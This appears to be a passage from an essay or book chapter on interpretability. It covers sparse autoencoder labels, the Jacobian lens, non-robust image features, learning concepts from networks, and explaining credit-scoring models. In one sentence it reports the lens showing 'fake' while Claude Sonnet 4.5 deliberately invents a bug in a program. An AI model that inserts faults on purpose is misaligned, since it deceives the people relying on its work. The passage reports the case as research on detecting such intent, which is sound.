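If a latent's label is correct, the latent should detect the labelled concept in new text, and raising its activation should make the model write about that concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in *AxBench* on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts taken from the published labels of existing autoencoders. The detection test included passages that used a relevant word in a different sense.

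| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

"Difference in means", about the simplest method available, averages the layer's values over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't. It uses the result as the concept's direction. For steering, a language model judged whether the text included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. A zero on any of the three made the combined score zero.

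Word counts beat the labelled latents at detection, although they may have benefited from quirks of the machine-written test passages. The fourth row of the table suggests that much of the problem was the labels. When Wu's team used labelled examples to pick the best latent for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable latent often existed, but its published label did not lead to it. The team partly blames the automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. Better selection did not improve steering, since a latent can be an excellent sign that a concept is present without being what the model uses to write about it.

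In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) object that these results are unfair to autoencoders. For human labels, they used the tags that users give to their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each latent, they measured how often it was active in a post and looked for the tag that its activity predicted best. A latent matched a tag well if it was active in most posts with that tag and in few without it. They discarded rare tags and latents that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the best 50 pairs.

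With these labels, steering on several forums worked about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but still worse than prompting. Dropping the test of influence on the output made only a modest difference, so latents that matched a tag well mostly affected what the model wrote about it. This is better evidence than a label score that some latents correspond to human concepts the model uses, because the researchers intervened and the text changed as expected from the label. But they selected the 50 best pairs, so the result doesn't show how many of the remaining latents have a meaning. AxBench started from given concepts and tested whether the labels would lead to them, which is closer to what someone has to do to explain a particular output.

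Practical results have also been disappointing. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues on an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers that used a few autoencoder latents worked on prompts like those in training, but on new kinds of prompts they did distinctly worse than a linear classifier that used the layer's values directly. The values evidently contained information about harmful intent that the chosen latents missed or divided up badly. The team decided to give autoencoder research lower priority.

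### Words that a model is ready to produce

A method from July 2026 starts from the other end. Instead of describing the texts that make a direction active, it asks which words the direction makes the model more likely to write. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For a given layer, they calculate how a small change in the layer's values would change the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand texts to get a matrix J. If h is the list of values at some point in the layer, the lens computes

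lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jh))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The function norm rescales the values, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words serve as the label. Averaging is important because it removes effects specific to a single text.

The team mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they told it to think about citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting, "orange" ranked first in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before it answered. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

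This is strong evidence for the labels, because the researchers derived them from effects on the model's output and then confirmed them by intervening. But each label is a word that the model might produce, and it can be unclear what fact that word records. In one example, the lens shows "fake" while the model reads fabricated search results, and the researchers infer that it has recognised the fabrication. In another, "fake" appears while the model invents a bug in a program, and they take it as a sign of the model's intention. Both interpretations are plausible, but they come from the context, since the word is the same. The lens also has labels only for single words or fragments, so it has none for a concept such as "share of the credit limit in use". In the first third of the layers, its lists are mostly noise.

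Most of the evidence so far comes from the company that built the models. *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, attempts to reproduce a small example on an open model.

### The unexplained remainder

None of these methods accounts for everything in a layer. The fully trained autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues captured about 85 percent of the variance in the layer's values, against 79 percent for the restricted ones. Another common measure is how much the model's prediction error rises when it continues with x̂ in place of x. Suppose its average error in predicting the next word is normally 2.0, rises to 2.3 with the reconstruction, and would rise to 8.0 if zeros replaced the whole layer. The reconstruction then adds 0.3 to the error out of a possible 6.0, or 5 percent. A small percentage can still be a large loss in performance. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI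 substituted the reconstructions of a very large autoencoder into GPT-4 in 2024, they found that it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

Even successful steering leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place. Jørgensen and Hansen first calculate this error, e = x − x̂, then change one latent, decode the result, and add e back before the model continues. The steered model therefore still runs partly on values that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

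An applicant also cannot learn much about her own case from an average. Suppose that a bank's score is a weighted sum of the values in a network's last layer, and that an autoencoder splits those values into a labelled part and a remainder. Her score of 45 might consist of 52 from the labelled part and −7 from the remainder. If the pass mark were 50, she would have passed on the labelled part alone. The bank could give her an accurate list of the labelled contributions, but the list would not explain why she was refused.

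The remainder is much larger for the J-lens. Gurnee's team tried to rebuild the layer's values from the directions of about 25 words, roughly the number that seem to be active at once, and never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance. They also obtained directions for whole concepts by asking the model to talk about something, and split each direction into a part the lens could put into words and a part it couldn't. The first part typically made up only 6 or 7 percent of the variance. Yet in the test with the sport and other categories, swapping that part brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5 percent. So variance is a poor measure of how much a feature matters to a particular output.

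A model may also classify using information other than what it reports. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each point across many layers, the model failed at questions that needed several silent steps of reasoning. But it did about as well as before at judging whether a text was positive or negative, and at answering multiple-choice questions. Granting or refusing a loan is also classification, so a network might do it largely with values that the lens does not put into words.

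Much of the nine tenths of a language model that the lens does not capture seems to consist of features that people could name with a better method. In one experiment, the model read a passage that called for an adjective next. When asked which word came next, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It appeared only when the model was asked what part of speech would follow. The model had to be using this familiar category in both cases. The team also found that the autoencoder latents the lens did not capture mostly concerned grammar and similar bookkeeping, much of which linguists have words for. The size of the uncaptured portion is therefore a poor guide to how many features would still have no name under a better method.

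## Whether networks use features for which people have no concept

Image classifiers are a better place than language models to look for features that no one can name, because their output can depend on differences people can't see. In one well-known example, a network classified a photograph of a panda correctly, but labelled it a gibbon, with even higher confidence, after researchers added a faint pattern of noise. The two versions look the same to a person. Such altered inputs are called *adversarial examples*, and many researchers at first thought the wrong labels were just malfunctions.

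### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the noise changes features that really do help to predict what a picture shows. They define their terms for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

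It is *robust* if it still agrees after an opponent has made the most damaging change δ from a set of permitted small changes:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a feature recording a dog's outline has an average agreement of 0.6, and no invisible change can shift it by more than 0.1. The feature is robust because its agreement is at least 0.5 in the worst case. Another feature has an average agreement of 0.3, but an invisible change can shift it by 0.5. It is useful but *non-robust* because its worst case is −0.2, which means the opponent can make it point to the wrong class.

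An invisible change can have such a large effect because it can alter every pixel at once. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. If a feature adds some of these numbers and subtracts the others, moving each by 1 in the right direction raises the feature by 3,072. Changing a single number from 0 to 255, which people might notice as a coloured dot, changes the feature by only 255.

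To test whether non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose a new class at random and altered the image very slightly until the network assigned it to that class. The network might then classify a picture of a dog as a cat, even though people would still see a dog. The researchers labelled that picture "cat" and trained a new network only on images altered and relabelled in this way. They then tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

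In a second version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a cat. Everything a person could see in these training images pointed to the wrong class, and a network that had learned what dogs look like would have called them cats in the test. The researchers also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs into a few broad classes. These are the new networks' accuracies on ordinary photographs:

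| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. Even the network trained with the fixed rule did more than four times as well, although every image it trained on had a label that a person would call wrong. It could only have learned to do this from the invisible changes, and what it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs, or it would not have helped in the test.

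Other researchers repeated and extended the experiments, and some questioned this interpretation. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the alterations could add traces of visible features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an alteration can shift it by 0.1. Among images labelled "cat" at random, the real cats would have 1.1 and the dogs −0.9, so the average would be 0.1 instead of 0, and a network could learn from that. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that this can happen with random labels, but reply that it cannot explain the result with the fixed rule, where the visible features strongly indicate the wrong class.

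Eric Wallace objected that the second network was only copying the first, since the first network had in effect supplied the labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that copying helps with new photographs only if the copied features work on new photographs, which is what they had claimed. This answer seems right. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed with him that some adversarial examples are just faults in a particular network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and separates them from the examples that exploit non-robust features.

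Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a network that relies on non-robust features can be both faithful and meaningful to people. But their experiment shows only that people can't see these features, and people can have a concept of something they can't see, such as ultraviolet light. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small but informative parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an explanation could mention the whiskers, even though the network's response to them is easier to disturb than a person's.

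### Artefacts

The relabelling experiment is good evidence that non-robust features are not just random noise, but it doesn't show that they record facts about dogs and cats. Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) called for a theory of the artefacts of deep learning. Buckner uses "artefacts" to mean systematic, repeatable patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. One of his examples is the Doppler effect, which makes a train's horn seem to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change.

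Another of his examples comes from signal processing, where engineers often approximate a signal by adding up waves. For a signal that jumps from −1 to 1, the sum is

(4/π)(sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …)

With five waves, the curve rises to about 1.18 just after the jump before it settles near 1. With 125 waves, the peak is still about 1.18, but much closer to the jump. An analyst could use this peak to find where the signal jumps, even though the signal itself never reaches 1.18. A feature in a network might likewise predict "dog" reliably because of something the network's own processing added.

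Ilyas's experiment does not rule this out. If an artefact regularly appears when a network processes a picture of a dog, it will help classify ordinary pictures of dogs. The team also compared five network designs and found that those that learned best from the relabelled images were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. This suggests that different networks rely on similar non-robust features, but networks that process images in similar ways could also produce similar artefacts.

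Buckner leaves open whether non-robust features are artefacts or real patterns that people lack the equipment to detect, just as most people lack the fourth kind of colour receptor that many animals have. He also stresses that an artefact can become good evidence once people know where it comes from, as when weather forecasters use Doppler shifts to estimate speeds. The artefact would then have a ready meaning, although part of that meaning would be about the instrument.

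Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful only to networks trained in a particular way. They used ordinary classifiers to generate images containing mainly non-robust features, and classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples to generate images containing mainly robust ones. They then trained new networks on each set, either with labels or by one of three methods that don't use labels, such as learning to restore images from noise. After training a network without labels, they fitted a simple classifier to what it had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the non-robust images gave 64.5 percent of the accuracy of ordinary images when the network learned from labels, but only 14.1 percent when it learned to restore images. The robust images gave 88.0 and 86.1 percent.

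Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This fits Buckner's suggestion that they may be artefacts, although it could also mean that the other training methods do not reward preserving such faint patterns. Both sets of features came from networks trained with labels, so training with labels cannot by itself explain why only the robust ones carried over to other methods. The team counts a feature as truly useful only if it works under several training methods, but someone explaining a particular classifier's output needs to know which features that classifier relied on, whether or not they work under other methods.

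In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. On tissue slides, a network trained only on altered and relabelled images was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. For recognising pneumonia on chest X-rays, the figures were 82 and 50 percent. However, the team used only random labels, so traces of visible features may have contributed, as in Goh's objection.

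They also tested a network that relied mainly on robust features. On the tissue slides, its accuracy was 76.1 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for the network that used all features. But when the researchers distorted the test images with blur, noise and changes of contrast, its accuracy was 45.8 percent, compared with 24.9 percent for the other network. The images were very small and the distortions artificial, so results on hospital scans might differ. Still, the experiment suggests that a hospital could have to choose between a classifier that is more accurate on familiar images and one that is easier to justify.

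### The sex of a patient in a photograph of the eye

It is hard to say what a non-robust feature records, partly because the researchers who study these features mostly want to measure their effects. Doctors have more reason to find out what a feature records. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from more than 284,000 patients. Among other things, the network predicted whether a patient was male or female, with an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 would be chance. Eye doctors knew of no sign that would let them tell a patient's sex from such a photograph.

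The team mapped the parts of each image that mattered most to the output. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the blood vessels, the macula (the area responsible for sharp vision) and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They did not show doctors what in those areas indicated a person's sex.

Yamashita and colleagues (2020) started instead with quantities that eye doctors could already measure, such as the colour around the optic disc and the angles of the vessels. A simple statistical model using these quantities identified the sex of healthy young volunteers with 77.9 percent accuracy. Always answering "male" would have been right about two thirds of the time, because that was the share of men among the 112 volunteers.

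Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, generated hypotheses by training a network to recognise sex from retinal images and studying maps of its sensitivity. They listed 14 ways male and female retinas might differ. Nine appeared in a separate set of images, and five of those appeared again in a third set. In male eyes, the vessels were longer, branched more often, had more junctions and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously recognised sex no better than chance and improved considerably after the training.

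Nobody has shown that these five differences account for the network's accuracy, so it may also rely on others. But all five are easy to describe. Doctors already had concepts for the length of a vessel and the darkness of a region, but did not know that these quantities differ between men and women. Experts' surprise is therefore not enough to infer that a network has found something for which people have no concept.

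### Learning concepts from a machine

Chess is a more promising place to look for new concepts, because the program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to extract concepts from it and teach them to people. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior alternatives from the same positions. If z⁺ is the list of values in one of the network's layers for a preferred line, and z⁻ the list for the alternative, they looked for a direction v, with few non-zero entries, such that

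v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

for as many pairs as possible. Each such direction was a candidate concept. The team kept a candidate only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on positions that illustrated it. They also checked for novelty, keeping directions that they could rebuild more accurately from the network's values for AlphaZero's own games than from its values for human games.

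Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player had only about a dozen puzzles in each round, so the smallest gain represents about one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts.

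If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, without a name or a definition. A grandmaster might find the right move and still be unable to say what the position shares with the examples, so the feature would not yet have ready meaning. But people often recognise a thing before they can describe it, and players who recognise the same pattern can agree on a word for it.

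In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that human words will often fail to match a model's internal categories, so people need new words, both to name machine concepts and to convey human concepts to machines more precisely. To introduce a word, they add it to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding on examples. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

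These tests show that a model can learn a new word, but people already understand length and variety, so the tests don't show that people can learn a new concept from a model. In the later *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to describe what the trained words meant. Some of the descriptions contained ordinary words that had much the same effect on the model as the new word, although people would see no connection in meaning. A label can therefore work well as an instruction to a model even if people can't tell what it stands for. For a new word to give a feature ready meaning, people would have to learn to apply it correctly, as the ophthalmologists did with the signs in the retina.

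### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

A network may also succeed by using features that have little to do with its task. Researchers sometimes name this problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

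Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes a network that beat human players at a video game of pinball. It moved the ball close to a valuable switch without using the flippers, then kept nudging the table to roll the ball back and forth over the switch. On a real machine, a few strong shoves would end the turn. The feature the network used can be described plainly as "nudging the table" and is irrelevant to playing well on a real machine, but before anyone analysed its play, observers might have thought that it had found a subtle feature of good pinball.

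Boge calls the opposite case the *Actually Smart Hans Problem*, and it is the form of what-opacity that is hardest to remove. A network succeeds because of a feature that is important to the subject and holds across the data, but people can't recognise the feature and may have no concept for it. Scientists would get accurate predictions without learning why they were accurate, and they could not use the feature to develop their own theories.

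When a network does well on familiar data using a feature that people can't name, the feature may be relevant to the task or may be a shortcut based on an accidental cue. Testing the network under new conditions can help to distinguish the two, because a shortcut is likely to fail once the cue is missing. But a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut. A radiologist also does worse with a blurred scan, even though the signs she looks for are relevant to the disease.

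Boge cites SciNet as an example of a network that can recover scientific quantities by itself. Iten and colleagues trained it to predict the position of a swinging pendulum, and it had to compress its information about the swing into three units. One unit came to track the damping and another the spring constant, the quantities physicists use to describe this kind of motion, while the third did almost nothing. As with mass in the collision data, the researchers already knew which quantities to look for. But physicists arrived at the concepts of quantum mechanics only after a long period of moving back and forth between experiment and theory, so Boge doubts that anyone could simply read equally strange concepts off a network.

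He also thinks that current networks would be poor teachers because they have only *functional concept proxies*. These are parts of a network that function as a concept in some tasks but lack the connections to other concepts needed to do so more generally. For instance, Bau and colleagues found units in an image generator that produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms, and no one who had the concept of a bed would think such smudges belonged with it. A network might therefore find an important pattern in the data but still produce a nonsensical account of it.

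Boge's evidence makes the problem plausible, but his confirmed examples are all quantities that people already understood, such as mass and the spring constant. Researchers could not yet tell a feature beyond all human concepts from one that nobody has studied for long enough. The non-robust features in photographs could be either kind, and neither the relabelling experiment nor the later tests can show which.

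A feature can be useful, and people can learn to recognise it, without it explaining what it predicts. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, argues that understanding why something happens requires an explanation that is at least roughly correct, that people have good grounds to accept, and that they can use to work out what would happen if things were different. Weather researchers have used almost no knowledge of the weather to train networks whose forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. A forecaster could rely on such a network without understanding why a storm was coming. Beisbart accepts that networks can still provide clues for a longer investigation. Delavari's study took this approach and identified five differences between male and female eyes, but explaining why men's retinal vessels are longer would take further research.

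## When hand-crafted features lessen the concern in credit decisions

Doctors had to study a trained network to learn how a photograph of the eye reveals a patient's sex. A lender can often avoid such research by building its model from features its staff already understand, which are usually hand-crafted. Hand-crafted features help only under certain conditions, which are easiest to see in a hypothetical scorecard.

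### A scorecard with three features

The lender accepts applicants who score at least 100 points.

| Feature | Most points | Middle | Fewest points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | clean: 60 | | recently late: 25 |
| Share of credit limit in use | under 30%: 50 | 30–80%: 30 | above 80%: 10 |
| Age of oldest account | over ten years: 40 | two to ten years: 25 | under two years: 10 |

Real credit scores rely on similar facts. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, gives payment history a weight of 35 percent, amounts owed 30 percent and length of credit history 15 percent.

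Suppose an applicant has recently paid late, uses 85 percent of her credit limit and opened her oldest account twelve years ago. She scores 25 + 10 + 40 = 75, and the lender refuses her. Compared with the best possible score, she lost 40 points for her use of credit, 35 for the late payment and none for the age of her account. Those are the reasons in order of size, and she can check each against her own records. She can also see that cutting her use below 30 percent would raise her score to 115, while cutting it to 50 percent would raise it only to 95. A clean payment record, with no other change, would raise it to 110.

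In a real scorecard, the points come from data on past loans. Analysts divide each feature into classes and calculate a weight of evidence for each class:

WoE = ln(share of defaulters in the class / share of other borrowers in the class)

If 30 percent of defaulters and 10 percent of other borrowers use more than 80 percent of their limit, the weight of that class is ln 3, or about 1.1. A logistic regression then gives each feature a coefficient, which might be 0.5 if the other features contain much of the same information. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) uses a scale on which every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. On that scale, being in the class would lower an applicant's score by 0.5 × 1.1 × 20/ln 2, or about 16 points.

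A program often suggests the class boundaries too. Bücker and colleagues used a program to divide the number of months since an applicant's last missed payment into classes, then merged two classes by hand because their default rates were in the wrong order. Such features are therefore partly learned, but they are still easy to understand because "no missed payment in the last 18 months" is equally clear whether a person or a program chose the 18.

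The order of the reasons depends on the comparison, even in a model this simple. Bücker and colleagues compare an applicant's points with the average for each feature instead of the maximum. Suppose the averages on the invented scorecard are 55 for payment record, 28 for use and 26 for age. The applicant is then 30 points below average for the late payment, 18 below for use and 14 above for age, so the late payment becomes the main reason. The lender has to choose a comparison, but either one gives the applicant reasons based on facts she recognises.

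Now suppose the lender keeps the table of points but replaces the three features with unnamed numbers from an embedding, like e₁, e₂ and e₃ in the earlier example. An e₂ above 0.8 earns 10 points and an e₂ below 0.3 earns 50. The applicant still scores 75, still loses 40 points on e₂, and would still reach 115 with a low enough e₂, but she no longer has reasons she could check or act on.

The original scorecard gave her usable reasons because it met four conditions:

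- Each feature records a fact that people recognise.
- People can follow the route from each feature to the score.
- No learned representation, such as an embedding, stands between the features and the score.
- The features are not proxies, meaning that they do not predict default merely by standing in for something else.

A model can meet some of these conditions and fail others, and choosing hand-crafted features does not guarantee any of them.

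### Hand-crafted features that nobody recognises

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse when they call a model transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The scorecard with e₁, e₂ and e₃ is simulatable, since anyone can add three numbers, but it is not decomposable.

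Lipton points out that some models with highly engineered or anonymous features are not decomposable, however simple their arithmetic. A lender's analyst might define a feature as the logarithm of the largest fall in an applicant's balance last month, multiplied by the ratio of weekday to weekend withdrawals. A loan officer who learned that the feature's value was 4.7 would know hardly more about the applicant than if she had read the value of e₂, even though a person chose every step and the feature might predict default well.

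Lipton argues that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data whose meaning is plain. The linear model's calculation is then simpler, but its inputs are harder to understand than the network's, which reverses the usual comparison between the two.

Later authors do not always apply Lipton's requirement. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts linear models as decomposable because each feature has a single weight that people can examine separately. The scorecard with unnamed numbers would meet that standard. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) is stricter, counting a logistic regression as decomposable only if its users can understand its variables.

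*Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (2018) gives an example from mortgage lending in which researchers imitated a bank's usual procedure. They computed four new variables from the original data and fitted a logistic regression to these and the applicant's age and economic level. The model was right for 77 percent of the test cases, but the new variables often reflected complicated relations among the original ones. To get explanations in terms of the original data, the researchers trained a decision tree to copy the whole system. The tree was right 71 percent of the time on average. Because it was trained to imitate the first system rather than to predict default as well as it could, the difference doesn't show how much accuracy must be lost by using readable features.

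Simple aggregates of bank data are usually much easier to recognise. In *PSD2 AI Explainable Model for Credit Scoring*, Llop Torrent, Visani and Bagli (2020) computed 106 features from three months of account transactions and balances, over periods of different lengths. They dropped 27 that nearly duplicated others, then kept the 20 that most influenced their model. Any loan officer can understand a feature such as the average balance over the last month, but a list of 106 similar averages would be hard to take in.

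Dubina, Kang and Suh (2019), in *Credit Scoring for Micro-Loans*, explicitly aimed for decomposability. Their company makes small loans through an app, and its activity logs yielded about 1,800 features, such as the number of purchases by week or by hour of the day. For the model, they selected only features that had an intuitive explanation and a calculation they could describe in plain language.

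### Boosted trees and the division of blame

Many lenders and researchers use boosted trees, which can be hard to follow even when every feature is familiar. A program fits a small decision tree to past loans, fits another to the errors that remain, and repeats this hundreds of times. The score is the sum of the trees' outputs. Each tree may use several features, so, as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes, it is hard to tell how much any one feature contributed.

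The number of trees is only part of the difficulty. Suppose that with a clean record otherwise, a late payment costs 20 points and heavy use of credit costs 10, but that the two together cost 60. An applicant has both. There are several ways to divide the 60 points between them:

```
                             late payment   heavy use
added to a clean record           20            10
removed from her record           50            40
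average over both orders          35            25
```

The top row adds up to only 30 points and the middle row to 90. The last row gives the *Shapley values*, which average a feature's effect over all possible orders of adding the features. They do add up to 60, which is one reason SHAP, a popular post-hoc explanation method, is based on them. Ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders. On the invented scorecard, by contrast, a late payment lowers the score by 35 points in every row, because its effect does not depend on the other features.

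All three rows are correct answers to different questions. Two tools can therefore give conflicting explanations of the same model without either being wrong, and an applicant who received both would not know which to believe.

Here too, the main reason given for an applicant's shortfall can depend on the comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious missed payment who was using 53 percent of the available credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed, the missed payment contributed most to the shortfall. They then compared the applicant with people who had also just passed but had more similar records of missed payments. These people used 27 percent of their credit on average, and the applicant's use of credit now contributed most, even though the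 applicant's record and the model were unchanged.

Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish a feature's contribution to the score from what it adds to the lender's knowledge. If people with otherwise identical records default 10 percent of the time, and learning how an applicant uses credit raises the estimate to 20 percent, the odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25. That information supplies ln 2.25, or 0.81, units of evidence. But if a record contains two copies of the same missed payment, each copy adds nothing once the other is known. A method that tested them one at a time would give both a value of zero, even if the missed payment had decided the case. A similar problem arises with the credit limit, the balance and the share of the limit in use, since any two of them determine the third. Because Sudjianto and Burakov know what these quantities are, they can avoid the problem by treating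 all three as one block.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have altered the result, which avoids dividing the blame among features. Hashemi and Fathi (2020) warn in *PermuteAttack* that such explanations can contradict each other, because one may involve changing a feature that another keeps the same. In the invented scorecard, the applicant would have passed with either lower use or a clean payment record. These two counterfactuals don't really contradict each other, because she can choose whichever change is easier.

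Chen and colleagues give a similar example from credit-score notices. The same person might receive praise for using less than 30 percent of their available credit and a warning about having fewer than five accounts. Chen and colleagues regard these messages as contradictory because the person cannot tell whether to use more credit or less. Both messages could be true, though, since someone can open an account and leave it unused. The notices omit the number of points at stake, which a published scorecard would supply.

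Lipton's more serious worry is that people may tune post-hoc explanations to sound acceptable. He compares this to university admissions, where officials have cited virtues such as leadership to explain decisions made on discriminatory grounds. Familiar feature names could make this easier, since "you use too much of your credit limit" sounds plausible whether or not it was the main reason for the decision.

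A different model can avoid some of the trouble with boosted trees. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes penalised logistic tree regression, which takes useful combinations of conditions from trees and adds them to a logistic regression as separate terms. In the example above, the lender could list "late payment and heavy use together" as a term that subtracts 30 points, in addition to 20 for the late payment and 10 for heavy use, so nobody would have to decide how to divide the extra 30. This works as long as the number of combinations stays small enough for people to read.

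### Unnamed numbers between the features and the score

Even if all of a neural network's inputs are named features, it can base its decision on quantities that nobody can name, such as the sum of credit use and rent share in an earlier example. The applicant could read all the inputs on the form but would not know what the lender had concluded from them.

The condition that there be no learned representation in between is somewhat too strict, as Chen and colleagues' own credit model shows. Their *two-layer additive risk model* has the same form as a small neural network, with a middle layer of ten numbers, each an estimate of the risk of default. But people decided which features could influence each number. For example, one estimate uses only the months since the oldest account opened, the months since the newest opened, and the average age of all accounts. The team calls this group of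 features "Trade Open Time" (a trade is a credit account).

Training set the weights in this model, but each intermediate number is still easy to interpret as the risk suggested by one part of the record. Chen and colleagues also required that a worse value of certain features could never lower the estimated risk. An explanation can therefore start with "your record of missed payments contributed most" and then give the specific facts behind it. The meaning of the intermediate numbers matters, and restricting what each one can combine is one way to preserve it.

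A feature with a familiar name can also be the output of another model. Chen's team and Bücker's team both used data from FICO that includes a feature called the external risk estimate, which Chen's team describes as a consolidated version of risk markers. When Bücker's team shuffled its values among applicants, the accuracy of one of their boosted-tree models fell more than when they shuffled any other feature. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that her external risk estimate was too low, but she would want to know why, and the lender could not find the answer in the scorecard.

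### Features that stand in for something else

A lender can satisfy the other three conditions and still give a bad reason. Suppose the invented scorecard deducts 30 points from anyone who lives in a village of fewer than 5,000 people. The feature is easy to recognise and its effect is easy to trace. If 80 percent of one ethnic group and 20 percent of another live in such villages, the first group loses an average of 24 points and the second loses 6. The rule creates an average gap of 18 points between the groups, even though ethnicity is not in the scorecard.

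Dubina and colleagues used features that could have this effect, including the population of an applicant's village, the distance to the nearest city, the regularity of the applicant's movements and the type of device. Each is easy to describe in a sentence. Bücker and colleagues cite the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which similarly warns that a model may learn combinations of borrower characteristics that are merely correlates of race or gender. A combination is harder to notice than a single feature, so checking the list of features is not enough.

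A feature can be a proxy for something other than membership in a protected group. Bücker and colleagues discuss a feature that records whether a second person is liable for a loan. Lenders often asked for a second person when they doubted the applicant's ability to pay, so such loans may have defaulted more often in the past. The feature is then a proxy for the lender's doubts, and a model that learned this pattern would give an applicant a better score for removing the second person, although this makes the loan less secure. An analyst can see that this result is absurd because she knows what the feature records, much as doctors saw what was wrong when asthma seemed to protect patients with pneumonia.

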